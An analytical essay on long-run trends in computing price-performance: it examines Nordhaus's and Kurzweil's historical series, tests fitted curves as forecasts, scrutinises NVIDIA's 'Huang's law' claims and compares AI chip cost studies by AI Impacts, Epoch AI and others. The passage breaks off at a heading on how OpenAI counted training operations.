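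Nordhaus documented in detail how he handled this problem. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person calculating by hand who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. For early calculators he used addition times and treated multiplication as repeated addition. For machines from the Second World War to about 1975 he used a formula by Kenneth Knight of RAND, which also accounts for memory and input and output time. For later machines he used scores on standard benchmark programs.

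He also used a measure from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose own list of machines inspired the study. Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, a draft of the later article, gives it as

power = 0.05 × [6 + log2(memory) + word length] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8].

The formula assumes seven additions for every multiplication and rates machines higher if they handle longer numbers. Memory has little influence, because doubling it adds only 1 to the numerator. The draft's worked example is a machine with 32-bit words and 640 bits of memory that does 20 million additions a second and takes five times as long to multiply as to add. Nordhaus gave its power as one million units, but the formula as printed gives about 32 million.

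An error like that doesn't affect a growth rate if it applies to every machine, but it does if it falls where two measures are joined, because it then raises or lowers the figures for all the machines on one side. Nordhaus tested for this by having a colleague time a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell personal computer. The Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times as powerful on the linked scale. Agreement within 15% after such a long chain of measures is impressive, though the test covers only the two operations that early machines could do.

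The choice of machines also matters. Jurvetson described each point as the best computing per dollar of its day, whereas Nordhaus used all 253 devices for which he could find minimal data. Nordhaus found that performance per dollar varied greatly between devices a century ago and very little by 2002, so choosing only the best machines makes the most difference in the early years. The data are also worst for those years. Nordhaus collected information on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the prices and speeds of only 12 reasonably reliable. Performance estimates for early machines differed by as much as a factor of three.

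The well-known series are also not independent. Kurzweil's source list, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes both Moravec's book and his online data. Nordhaus started from the same data, found it poorly documented and sometimes wrong, and went back to original records. According to AI Impacts, the series that Muehlhauser and Rieber extended to 2014 also came largely from Moravec. Agreement between these charts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate surveys.

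Jurvetson introduced another error when he redrew the chart. A reader of *Moore's Law over 120 Years* noticed that a point Kurzweil had placed at 2008 now sat at about 2004. Jurvetson found that he had distorted the chart while enlarging it for a slide, and he replaced it. If computing per dollar doubles every year, a four-year shift corresponds to a factor of 16. The seven newest points on his chart were all NVIDIA GPUs, after 30 years dominated by general-purpose processors. A comment under the chart gives the newest card's speed as 11 to 44 trillion calculations per second, a fourfold range that equals two years of growth at that rate.

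### Whether the disputed points matter

Critics have singled out two data points on Kurzweil's chart. One is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which appears at around 1900 with a speed and a price, although Babbage designed it in the nineteenth century and nobody built it in his lifetime. The other is the IBM 7090, a large transistor computer from about 1960, whose price they dispute. Kurzweil replied that removing such points barely changes the trend.

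The reply holds for the average growth rate. In a straight-line fit, an error of e orders of magnitude in one machine changes the slope by

e × (t − m) / Σ(tᵢ − m)²,

where t is that machine's year, m is the average year and the sum runs over all the machines. Suppose a chart has 50 machines spread evenly from 1900 to 2000. A tenfold error in a 1960 machine changes the slope by 0.0002 orders of magnitude a year, and the same error in a 1900 machine changes it by 0.0012. Kurzweil's curve rises by 0.144 orders of magnitude a year on average over the century, so neither error changes the result by even 1%.

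The reply is much weaker for the claim that growth sped up, because that claim compares recent doubling times with one from the early twentieth century, when there are few machines. Suppose five machines, ten years apart, cover 1900 to 1940. A tenfold error in computing per dollar for the earliest changes the fitted slope by 0.02 orders of magnitude per year, which turns a three-year doubling time into 2.5 or 3.8 years, depending on the direction of the error. A made-up price for a machine that was never built can therefore badly distort the early trend.

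### Nordhaus's flat half-century

A larger objection comes from Nordhaus's results. In an earlier draft of *The Progress of Computing*, which covered 107 devices, Nordhaus (2001) found "perhaps a factor of ten" of improvement in the century before the Second World War, which is a doubling every 30 years. From 1940 to 2001, he found average growth of 55% a year, or a doubling every 19 months.

The published 2007 version, which covers more than twice as many devices, further weakens the case for prewar growth. Nordhaus estimated that the trend broke in 1944, although neighboring years fit almost as well. Before 1945, the fitted cost of computing fell by 0.6% a year with a standard error of 1.0%, which is indistinguishable from no trend.

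His percentages are logarithmic rates, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the rate, and 69% a year means a doubling every year. The table compares these doubling times with Kurzweil's formula at the middle of each period, taking the first period as 1900 to 1945.

| Period | Nordhaus's rate of cost decline | Doubling time from that rate | Doubling time on Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
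| Before 1945 | 0.6% | no clear trend | 3.1 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Kurzweil and Nordhaus nearly agree on the total improvement since World War II. From 1945 to 2005, Kurzweil's formula gives 11.3 orders of magnitude and Nordhaus's rates give 12.2. Nordhaus's averages of 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year afterward mean doublings every 1.9 and 1.1 years, close to Kurzweil's "two years" and "one year".

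Estimates of how much computing per dollar improved between 1900 and 1940 differ widely. Kurzweil's formula gives a factor of 6,000, while Nordhaus's fitted rate gives a factor of 1.3. Muehlhauser and Rieber's data falls in between. AI Impacts read it as a tenfold gain every 20 years before the 1940s, which would be a factor of about 100 over the same period.

Some of the gap may come from different definitions of cost. Kurzweil divided speed by the price of the machine, whereas Nordhaus added an estimate of operating costs and began his series with a clerk working by hand. A mechanical calculator still needed a clerk to operate it. In a 1909 comparison by the manufacturer Burroughs, an adding machine made its operator six times as fast, but a cheaper machine would not have lowered the operator's wages.

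If Nordhaus is even roughly right about the prewar years, the first third of the smooth curve does not hold. The rest of the record shows a jump in the 1940s, a slowdown in the 1970s and another jump in the 1980s. Progress was extraordinary, but this pattern gives little reason to expect the doubling time to keep shrinking.

AI Impacts noticed that the prices on the main chart in Nordhaus's 2001 draft seem to differ from those in other sources, including Moravec, by about seven orders of magnitude. It repeats the warning on its copy of the underlying data and hasn't resolved the discrepancy. If every price is off by the same factor, the 55% growth rate is unaffected. But anyone who used the chart to predict when $1,000 would buy a given speed would be off by about 23 years, assuming a doubling every year.

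The published article has a smaller error in its table of typical costs, which lists a million units of computing power at $25.70 in the 1940s and $76.40 in the 1950s. The next table shows costs falling by 39% a year between those decades. A 1950s cost of about 76 cents would fit that decline, so the printed figure is apparently 100 times too high.

### A check from different data

In their 2008 *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom fitted price trends using a list of computers compiled by John McCallum. AI Impacts found no sign that this list draws directly on Moravec. Sandberg and Bostrom found that computing per dollar, measured in instructions per second, grew tenfold every 5.6 years (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 5.9), which is a doubling every 1.7 years. On LINPACK, a benchmark that solves systems of linear equations, it grew tenfold every 7.7 years (interval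 6.5 to 9.2), or doubled every 2.3 years. AI Impacts adopted the 7.7-year figure.

Over 20 years, the instruction rate gives a 3,700-fold improvement and the LINPACK rate about 400-fold. The narrow intervals do not account for the error from picking the wrong unit. The LINPACK series counts FLOP, so it is closer to what an AI forecaster needs, though neither series includes the kind of GPUs that AI developers now use.

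Sandberg and Bostrom also found that growth in instructions per dollar slowed in the 1970s and 1980s and then sped up, most recently to tenfold every 3.5 years. Nordhaus used McCallum's data too in his later work, so the two studies aren't fully independent. Still, more than one analysis shows the slowdown, which a smooth double exponential leaves out.

### Testing a fitted curve

A curve that looks good on a chart spanning 20 orders of magnitude can still forecast badly. Changing the start date is a quick way to find out how much a rate depends on the period. With an end date of 2006, Nordhaus's figures give these average doubling times:

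| Start date | Average doubling time to 2006 |
|---|---|
| 1850 | 3.6 years |
| 1945 | 1.5 years |
| 1975 | 1.3 years |
| 1985 | 1.0 years |

All four averages are accurate. The one starting in 1850 doesn't describe any actual period, because it mixes almost a century of near stagnation with 60 years of very fast growth. The one from 1985 starts just after the slowest postwar decade.

A closer fit doesn't by itself show whether one curve or several straight segments better describe the trend, because more adjustable numbers always improve the fit to data already in hand. A plain exponential has two adjustable numbers, Kurzweil's formula has three, and Nordhaus's version has a separate slope for each period. In Nordhaus's regression, only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear. The slowdown of 1975 is borderline, and the other changes are indistinguishable from noise.

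The most informative test is to fit a trend to only the earlier years and compare its forecast with what happened later. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that anyone who had used a plain exponential for a ten-year forecast at any point in the past century would have been consistently wrong, by a margin that grew with each decade. To test this, the table extends Nordhaus's rate for each period by ten years and compares the result with his rate for the next period.

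| Forecast date | Forecast gain over ten years | Gain on Nordhaus's later rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 1.1 times | 91 times | 86 times too low |
| 1955 | 91 times | 70 times | 1.3 times too high |
| 1965 | 70 times | 38 times | 1.9 times too high |
| 1975 | 38 times | 8.7 times | 4.3 times too high |
| 1985 | 8.7 times | 1,690 times | 194 times too low |
| 1995 | 1,690 times | 437 times | 3.9 times too high |

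A real forecaster would have done somewhat worse, because Nordhaus fitted all his periods together and so used later data. Four of the six forecasts were modestly too optimistic, and the other two were far too pessimistic. The post is right that plain exponentials have sometimes missed huge gains, but wrong that they have done so consistently.

Kurzweil's formula differs widely from Nordhaus's figures for two of the three decades from 1975 to 2005, even though he fitted it with hindsight. It gives a 90-fold gain in computing per dollar for 1975 to 1985, compared with Nordhaus's 8.7-fold, and a 160-fold gain for 1985 to 1995, compared with nearly 1,700-fold. It is closer for 1995 to 2005, at 315-fold compared with 437-fold.

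In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran this kind of test on cost records for 62 technologies. They fitted six proposed laws to the early part of each record and scored the forecasts for the rest. The most accurate law relates cost to the total amount produced so far, and a plain exponential in time was nearly as accurate. Forecast errors grew with the number of years ahead.

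Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, derived how fast they should grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady average drift. In the simplest version of their model, the standard error of a forecast h years ahead, based on m years of data, is

σ × √(h + h²/m),

where σ is the size of a typical yearly shock. The h inside the root comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast date. The h²/m comes from having measured the drift imperfectly, and it dominates once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reaches back. Suppose σ is 0.3 on a natural-log scale and there are 20 years of data. The standard error is then a factor of 1.4 after one year, 2.5 after seven and 6.7 after 20. Farmer and Lafond also allowed shocks in neighboring years to be related, which widens the range.

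The formula assumes that the average rate stays the same, so its error bars are reasonable for ordinary decades but far too narrow for decades when the trend breaks. With ten years of data and the same σ, the standard error of a ten-year forecast is a factor of 3.8, but the 1985 forecast in the table missed by a factor of 194.

### A thousandfold by 2030

The LessWrong post turns this dispute into predictions that can be checked. Its author added one machine to Kurzweil's chart, AMD's RX 7600 graphics card, which did 21.4 trillion FP32 operations per second for $270. He judged that the long trend had held through 2023, fitted a double exponential by eye and got a current doubling time of 0.93 years. From this he projected that computing per dollar would improve about 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with about 10-fold on a plain exponential.

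The projected factor of 1,000 doesn't follow from the doubling time. Doubling every 0.93 years for seven years gives a factor of about 180, and letting the doubling time shrink as it does in Kurzweil's formula raises that only to about 230. Kurzweil's formula itself gives 260. To reach 1,000, the doubling time would have to fall from 0.93 years to about 0.54 by 2030. A commenter said he was "extremely confused" about how the curve could give that number. The author answered that it was a rough reading of the chart and that he would guess at least two orders of magnitude. The fit supports a factor of around 200, which is still 20 times the plain exponential.

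The RX 7600 was also well below the trend. Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000 in 2023, more than 130 times the 8 × 10^13 that the card delivered in FP32. According to the formula, the card's performance per dollar should have been available by 2016. The chart's curve climbs 21 orders of magnitude, so a miss of two is a tenth of its height and easy to overlook. Kurzweil didn't define a "calculation" as an FP32 operation, so using a shorter number format is arguably fair. The highest 8-bit rating that commenters gave for NVIDIA's RTX 4090 works out to 8.3 × 10^14 per $1,000, still short by a factor of 13.

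The post's table of rival chips also mixes number formats. It labels the speeds of the RX 7600 and RTX 4090 as FP8, but both are single-precision (FP32) speeds, and the RX 7600's is labelled correctly in the text. The H100 figure they are compared with is a true 8-bit rating, and it assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers. On those figures the H100 has the best price-performance in the table, but the ranking reverses when the chips are compared in the same format. The RTX 4090 delivered over six times as much computing per dollar as the H100 in ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, and the RX 7600 delivered about 36 times as much as the H100 in FP32.

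The post mainly argues that recent trends cover only the GPU, and that each technology starts slowly, accelerates and then flattens until another replaces it. A short record would therefore miss the next replacement. The jump of the 1980s shows that this concern is fair. But the post gives no reason to expect the replacement before 2030, or to expect it to return the trend to Kurzweil's curve.

Commenters raised physical limits, since transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms and stacking them doesn't make each one more efficient. The author replied that price can fall even if chips stop getting faster. According to accounts collected by another commenter, AMD had revenue of 23 billion dollars in 2023 and direct costs of 12 billion, so selling everything at cost would have given buyers 1.9 times as much per dollar. For NVIDIA, with revenue of 61 billion and direct costs of 17 billion,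 the factor is 3.6. Both calculations leave no money for research. Cheaper manufacturing could add more, but eliminating margins alone would fall far short of a factor of 100.

The same commenter, a former chip designer, found a slowdown in Wikipedia's list of the cheapest computing. Computing per dollar rose a hundredfold in the six years to 2003, again in the nine years to 2012, and again in the eleven years to the RX 7600. The doubling time therefore lengthened from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7, whereas under a double exponential it would shorten. The list is not a strong source, because AI Impacts couldn't substantiate one of its prices, but a series built from the cheapest machines is close to what Kurzweil's chart is meant to show.

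The forecast paths can now be compared with the hardware that companies were buying at the start of 2026. Epoch AI's chip series, which excludes gains from shorter number formats, grew 49% a year and covers 2.75 years of the forecast. Its final figure is equivalent to about 8.8 × 10^13 16-bit operations per second per $1,000.

| Path | Gain in price-performance over 2.75 years from 2023 |
|---|---|
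| Plain exponential, 10 times by 2030 | 2.5 times |
| Epoch AI's measured trend | 3.0 times (2.3 to 4.0) |
| Kurzweil's formula | 8.4 times |
| Double exponential reaching 1,000 times by 2030 | 9.8 times |

The range for the measured trend is Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval. The plain exponential falls inside it, and both double exponentials are more than twice its upper end. The growth factors are comparable, but the levels aren't, because Epoch AI's series covers specialized AI chips and the post started from a cheap graphics card. If growth from that card followed the thousandfold path, $270 would buy about 270 trillion FP32 operations per second by late 2026, four times the speed of an H100 in that format. On the plain exponential, it would buy 58 trillion.

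A new kind of hardware could still make the thousandfold forecast come true. Computing per dollar had grown by a factor of 3.0 by the end of 2025, so it would have to double about every six months until 2030. In the fastest decade in Nordhaus's series, it doubled every 11 months.

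## AI chip performance and price since 2006

The newest machines on the hundred-year chart of computing per dollar are NVIDIA GPUs, and NVIDIA makes the boldest claims about how fast they improve. These claims are known as "Huang's law", after Jensen Huang. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on NVIDIA's blog, Merritt credits IEEE Spectrum with coining the name and a Wall Street Journal column with popularizing it.

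Huang's law has no fixed rate. Epoch AI gives the original wording as a 25-fold improvement every five years, which is a doubling every 13 months. Bill Dally's 2023 claim of 1,000-fold in ten years means a doubling every 12 months. By 2024 NVIDIA was claiming 1,000-fold in eight years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traced that version to a comparison of two chips. The P100 of 2016 does 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the B200 of 2024 does 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second if it can skip half the numbers. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic the B200 can do about 2,500 trillion, so the like-for-like gain is about 130-fold. That is a doubling every 14 months, which is still much faster than Moore's law.

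### Multiplying out the thousandfold claim

Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, compared the K20X, a 2012 GPU rated at 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, rated at 4,000 trillion. That is a 1,015-fold increase in ten years. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the comparison to the B200 and raised the claim to a 5,000-fold increase in 12 years.

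| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Specialized instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Larger chip | none | 2 |
| Product of the factors | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| Ratio of the rated speeds | 1,015 | 5,076 |

The factors multiply out correctly to within about 5%, but the chart behind them compares unlike figures. Its vertical axis is labeled as 8-bit operations, but the K20X figure is a 32-bit speed and the H100 figure assumes sparsity. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 does about 66 trillion operations per second, only 17 times as many as the K20X. On that measure, speed doubled every 2.5 years, which is slower than Moore's law. The remaining factor of 60 came from changes in what the chip calculates and how it does so.

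### How much of each gain is left

The number-format factor of 16 comes from going from 32 bits to 8. Binary multiplication works like long multiplication, with every digit of one number multiplied by every digit of the other, so a quarter of the bits needs roughly a sixteenth of the circuitry. This fits Dally's energy figures of 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 32-bit floating-point multiplication and 0.2 for an 8-bit integer one. In his breakdown, the step from 8 bits to 4 added only another factor of 2. Designers can halve the format just twice more before reaching a single bit, so at that rate shorter formats can add at most another factor of 4.

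Specialized instructions have even less room left to improve efficiency. Before a GPU can calculate anything, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and collect the numbers involved, which Dally estimates takes about 30 picojoules. A 16-bit multiply-add takes only 1.5 picojoules, so when each instruction did only one, the overhead used 20 times as much energy as the calculation. NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small matrices, spread the same overhead over many multiplications. In the 8-bit version, the calculations take 160 picojoules per instruction. Dally's slide gives the overhead as 16%, which is its share of the total energy. The slide's earlier entries divide overhead by the energy used for calculation, which would give 19% here. Eliminating the overhead would make the operation at most 1.19 times as efficient.

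Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. NVIDIA's version requires at least two zeros in every group of four numbers, and it doubles the rated speed. A developer who has not pruned a model to fit that pattern gets no speedup. Dally hopes to raise the share of zeros in future chips, which could yield another factor of 2 or so if models tolerate the extra zeros.

Manufacturing is the only one of the original four factors that clearly recurs, and its 2.5-fold gain in ten years is a doubling only every 7.6 years. The B200 gained an additional factor from size by joining two dies, each as large as current equipment can make. NVIDIA can join more dies, but each one adds to the cost and power consumption.

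The fivefold gain from the H100 to the B200 shows how the sources of improvement have shifted. Halving the width of the number format gave a factor of 2, doubling the silicon gave another 2, and better manufacturing gave 1.2. Merritt reports that Dally is confident Huang's law will continue. Yet in his 2024 slides, Dally puts the past gain in hardware efficiency at 1,250-fold and expects only a further tenfold from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. A tenfold gain would sustain one doubling a year for a little over three years.

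### Studies that found a slowdown

AI Impacts examined GPU prices during the same decade and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) estimated that the price of FP32 computing was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter-century. The estimate used peak speeds and launch prices, mostly from Wikipedia. A second dataset, with speeds measured on the Passmark benchmark, gave a tenfold fall every 12 years. Grace (2017) announced the result as tentative and called the investigation "cursed" because resolving one conflict between sources usually exposed several more. AI Impacts also warned that its error-checking was biased, since people look for mistakes mainly when a result seems unbelievable.

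AI Impacts' follow-up, *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), used 38,138 market prices for 352 GPUs and found that how fast prices fell depended heavily on the type of arithmetic. The price of computing was falling tenfold every 17 years in FP32, every 10 years in ordinary FP16, and about every 5 years for the 16-bit multiply-adds that Tensor Cores do. AI Impacts suspected that 16-bit arithmetic was "catching up" as designers gave it more room on the chip, which would be a one-off gain.

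Epoch AI's more recent data can be used to test those rates as forecasts. From the P100 in 2016 to the GB300 in 2025, performance per dollar rose about 37-fold, measured in bit-operations and adjusted for inflation. Over nine years, the three AI Impacts rates give increases of 3.4-fold, 7.9-fold and 63-fold. The fastest rate was too optimistic, but a forecast based on the FP32 rate would have been too low by a factor of 11. Evidently, part of the catching up was still to come in 2019.

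AI Impacts' 2019 study and a later citation of it both contain errors. Cryptocurrency miners had pushed up GPU prices in 2017, so AI Impacts also fitted a trend to FP16 prices from 2015 and 2016 alone. It reported a fall of 14% a year and equated this with a tenfold fall in 8 years, but at 14% a year a tenfold fall takes 15 years. One of the two figures must be wrong, and AI Impacts used the 8-year figure in its summary table as evidence that the mining boom hadn't distorted the trend. Epoch AI's 2022 survey of earlier work listed the study's results as 14.7 years for FP32 and 6.1 years for Tensor Cores, neither of which matches AI Impacts' conclusions.

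### Why the FP32 estimates differ

Epoch AI's 2022 study of 470 GPUs, which found a doubling time of 2.46 years, looks incompatible with AI Impacts' rate of tenfold in 17 years. Both concern peak FP32 speed per dollar. Most of the disagreement comes from which chips, years and prices each study counted:

| Chips, years and prices | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|
| All 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 (Epoch AI) | 8.2 years |
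| Best value each month, 2006–2021 (Epoch AI) | 9.8 years |
| Best value at launch prices, 2007–2020 (AI Impacts) | 12.5 years |
| The same, 2011–2019 (AI Impacts) | 13.5 years |
| Near-best value at market prices, 2011–2020 (AI Impacts) | 17 years |

AI Impacts preferred market prices because buyers actually pay them, though it admitted that its source tracked prices at online retailers, not the bulk deals that AI companies make. Neither launch prices nor retail prices exactly match what a company pays when it buys thousands of chips at once.

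Epoch AI concluded that Huang's law was "strongly overstated" because FP32 speed per chip rose about 4.5-fold every five years in its data, not 25-fold. FP32 speed is a fair measure of general GPU progress, but using it to test a claim about AI is harsh because it misses most of what Tensor Cores contribute. Epoch AI also found that FP16 price-performance doubled every 2.3 years across 91 GPUs, which is statistically indistinguishable from the FP32 rate, but those figures seem to leave out Tensor Cores too. Epoch AI dismissed AI Impacts' much faster Tensor Core trend because the trend rested on nine data points, which was a reasonable objection at the time.

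### Newer series that include Tensor Cores

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 NVIDIA data center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, using Tensor Core speeds wherever a chip had them. Peak FP16 speed without sparsity grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found that slower rate using data on over 170 AI chips from many makers.

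Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. They left out rarely used chips, and they put Tensor Cores and ordinary circuits in one trend, whereas Epoch AI kept them separate. They argue for pooling because the two kinds of circuit compete for the same space, so a designer can give up one to get more of the other. Pooling does measure what a buyer gained, but it also includes a one-off jump in the growth rate. They say the arrival of FP16 hardware in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017 raised FP16 speed by roughly a factor of ten. For the fastest GPU of each year, growth of 68.7% a year compounds to about 12,000-fold over 18 years. Without the tenfold jump, it would be about 1,200-fold, or a doubling every 1.8 years, which is slightly faster than the two-year version of Moore's law and much slower than Huang's law.

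Higher prices offset a good part of the speedup. Launch prices grew 14.8% a year across all the GPUs and 22.7% a year for the fastest ones, so FP16 speed per dollar grew 41% a year, doubling every two years. Speed grew more quickly for the fastest chips than for the rest, but speed per dollar grew slightly more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues dropped about a third of the GPUs from the price analysis because NVIDIA rarely publishes prices for its best chips.

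Epoch AI's latest series is based on what buyers spent, so it follows the market more closely than a list of chip models can, but it is also affected by events that have little to do with technology. The H20, which NVIDIA weakened to comply with United States export rules, gave less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Without the H20, the average for the second quarter of 2024 would have been 8% higher, so export policy explains some of the flat period before Blackwell.

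The series weights speed by the number of bits, which cancels the advantage of shorter formats only if halving the bits doubles the speed. On NVIDIA's newest chips, halving the bits more than doubles the speed. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the B300 runs at 4,500 trillion operations per second in 8 bits and 14,000 trillion in 4 bits, which is 3.1 times as fast. Epoch AI credits the closely related GB300 with roughly 200 times the P100's performance, a figure the chip can reach only on its 4-bit rating. If the GB300 has the same speed ratio between formats as the B300, rating it in 8 bits would cut its score by more than a third. Refitting the trend to Epoch AI's published quarterly data with that change lowers the growth from 49% a year to about 40%, a doubling every 2.1 years. The original rate suits only buyers who will use 4-bit arithmetic.

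The main estimates of performance per dollar line up as follows.

| Series | Speed counted | Price counted | Chips counted | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Peak FP32 | Launch | Best value | 3.0–4.8 years |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Measured, Passmark | Market | Near-best value | 3.7 years |
| AI Impacts, 2019 | Peak FP32 | Market | Near-best value | 5.1 years |
| AI Impacts, 2019 | Peak FP16, Tensor Cores included | Market | Near-best value | 1.5 years |
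| Epoch AI, 2022 | Peak FP32 | One price per model | 470 GPUs, equally weighted | 2.46 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Peak FP16, Tensor Cores included | Launch, unadjusted for inflation | NVIDIA data center GPUs | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Peak bit-operations | Purchase, in 2025 dollars | 24 chips, weighted by spending | 1.7 years |

None of these series uses rental prices, which many developers pay. In 2017, AI Impacts noted that the rent on a cloud machine without GPUs had fallen from $1.17 to $0.62 an hour in two and a half years. That was faster than its GPU trends, but it covers only one machine. Purchase prices are also measured in different ways. An older Epoch AI series divided the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so its price per GPU included networking hardware, while the current series uses the price of the chip module alone.

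### Two chips compared

Comparing two chips shows the effect of these choices most clearly. The H200 has the same processor speed as the H100 of 2022 but more memory, and the B300 came out in 2025. In 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity, the H200 does 1,979 trillion operations per second and the B300 does 4,500 trillion. The B300 reaches 14,000 trillion in 4-bit arithmetic, but the H200 has no 4-bit circuits, so its fastest format is 8-bit.

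The H200 is rated at 700 watts and the B300 at 1,100 watts. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the B300 gives 2.57 times as much bit-weighted speed per dollar as the H200, which implies it costs about 1.38 times as much. They estimated the B300's price and power from those of a larger system, so the last two rows of the table are approximate.

| B300 relative to H200 | Same format (8-bit) | Weighted by bits | Each chip's fastest format |
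|---|---|---|---|
| Per chip | 2.3 times | 3.5 times | 7.1 times |
| Per dollar | 1.7 times | 2.6 times | 5.1 times |
| Per watt | 1.4 times | 2.3 times | 4.5 times |

Someone could therefore describe the same pair of chips as a sevenfold advance or a 40% one. Over the three years since the H100, doubling every year (Huang's law) would give a factor of 8, and doubling every two years (Moore's law) would give a factor of 2.8. The top right figure nearly matches Huang's law, while every figure in the left column is below the Moore's law rate.

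The B300 is also two dies joined together, and each die's 8-bit speed is only 14% higher than the H200's. The rest of the 8-bit gain came from using twice as much silicon. This helps developers who have limited space or need fast links between processors, but it does little to improve performance per dollar or per watt.

Newer NVIDIA chips can be worse for scientific simulations, which often need 64-bit numbers. The 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's top chips peaked with the H100 and then declined as designers used the space for AI instead. AMD's best 2025 chip is about 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's B300 in 64-bit arithmetic.

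### Why shorter formats should count

Developers do run models in 8 bits and get the extra speed, which an FP32 series doesn't capture. Our World in Data, whose series uses FP32, notes that newer GPUs often support faster but less precise formats. Merritt describes how the H100's Transformer Engine switches between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic as a model runs. Comparing the H100's FP32 speed with an older chip's measures circuits that an AI workload may barely use.

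There is also some evidence that 4-bit numbers can be accurate enough. Dally reported that an experimental NVIDIA chip ran BERT, a language model, in 4-bit integers with negligible loss of accuracy. Plain 4-bit integers can round a number by as much as 33%, so the engineers gave every group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor. However, BERT is tiny by current standards, and rounding generally does less harm when running a finished model than when training one. A 4-bit speed is therefore a fair measure of progress only for work that can use 4-bit numbers without losing quality.

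The objection to counting gains from shorter number formats is about forecasting. Del Sozzo and colleagues call it implausible that bit widths can keep shrinking, and the arithmetic supports them. Doubling every year for another decade would require a further 1,000-fold gain, and shorter formats can supply perhaps a factor of 4 of that. It makes sense to include the shift from 32 bits to 4 in a history of what chips could do for AI, but to remove it from the growth rate before extending the trend.

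### Peak and achieved speed

All but one of the series above use peak speed, which manufacturers calculate from a chip's specifications. The calculation assumes the highest clock speed, which a chip can hold only briefly before it overheats. In 2017 AI Impacts argued that using peak speed shouldn't affect the trend, because actual speed is probably a roughly constant fraction of the peak.

Results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times the training of standard models, suggest that the fraction of peak speed chips reach in practice varies. According to Dally's slides, software improvements alone made NVIDIA's A100 train up to 2.5 times as fast as in its first submission. Two and a half years after that submission, the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the original A100 result. If both maximums come from the same test, the new hardware contributed a factor of 2.7, so the peak ratings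 on Dally's chart, which imply 3.2, slightly overstated the hardware gain. They also left out the software gain. The combined improvement is equivalent to a doubling every 11 months, faster than most versions of Huang's law, though NVIDIA was quoting the best of eight tests.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor, has grown more slowly than peak speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that it doubled only every 3.4 years. A chip can't reach its peak speed when data arrives too slowly, which often happens when generating text with a large model. By Dally's figures, the B200 has five times the H100's rated speed but only 2.4 times its memory bandwidth. A task limited by memory bandwidth would therefore run about 2.4 times as fast on the B200, whatever number format the developer uses for the comparison.

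### Prices in 2026

The available data can't yet show whether higher chip or memory prices slowed progress in 2026. Epoch AI's data end with 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. The 49% rate on its dashboard is still fitted to data through that year. Del Sozzo and colleagues' data end with the B300, so NVIDIA's claims about its 2026 chips haven't been tested against either dataset.

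Epoch AI assigns each chip model a single price for as long as it sells, except for the H100 and H200, which it prices at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. If a shortage raised the price of chips already on the market, the increase would not appear in the data unless Epoch AI revised its figures.

If every AI chip became 20% more expensive, performance per dollar would drop by 17%, undoing five and a half months of growth at the trend rate of 49% a year. Prices would have to rise by 49%, with no improvement in the mix of chips sold, to cancel a full year's growth. If the GB300 is rated by its 8-bit performance, the trend is 40% a year, and a 40% price rise would be enough.

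## Growth in training compute compared with Moore's law

Chips have roughly doubled in performance per dollar every two years, but the largest AI training runs have grown several-fold every year. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which made this gap famous, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year, compared with a doubling every two years under Moore's law. The 3.4-month figure was accurate for a five-year period that was already ending when OpenAI published it. The comparison with Moore's law was misleading from the start because Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, not the amount of computing that developers buy.

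### How OpenAI counted operations

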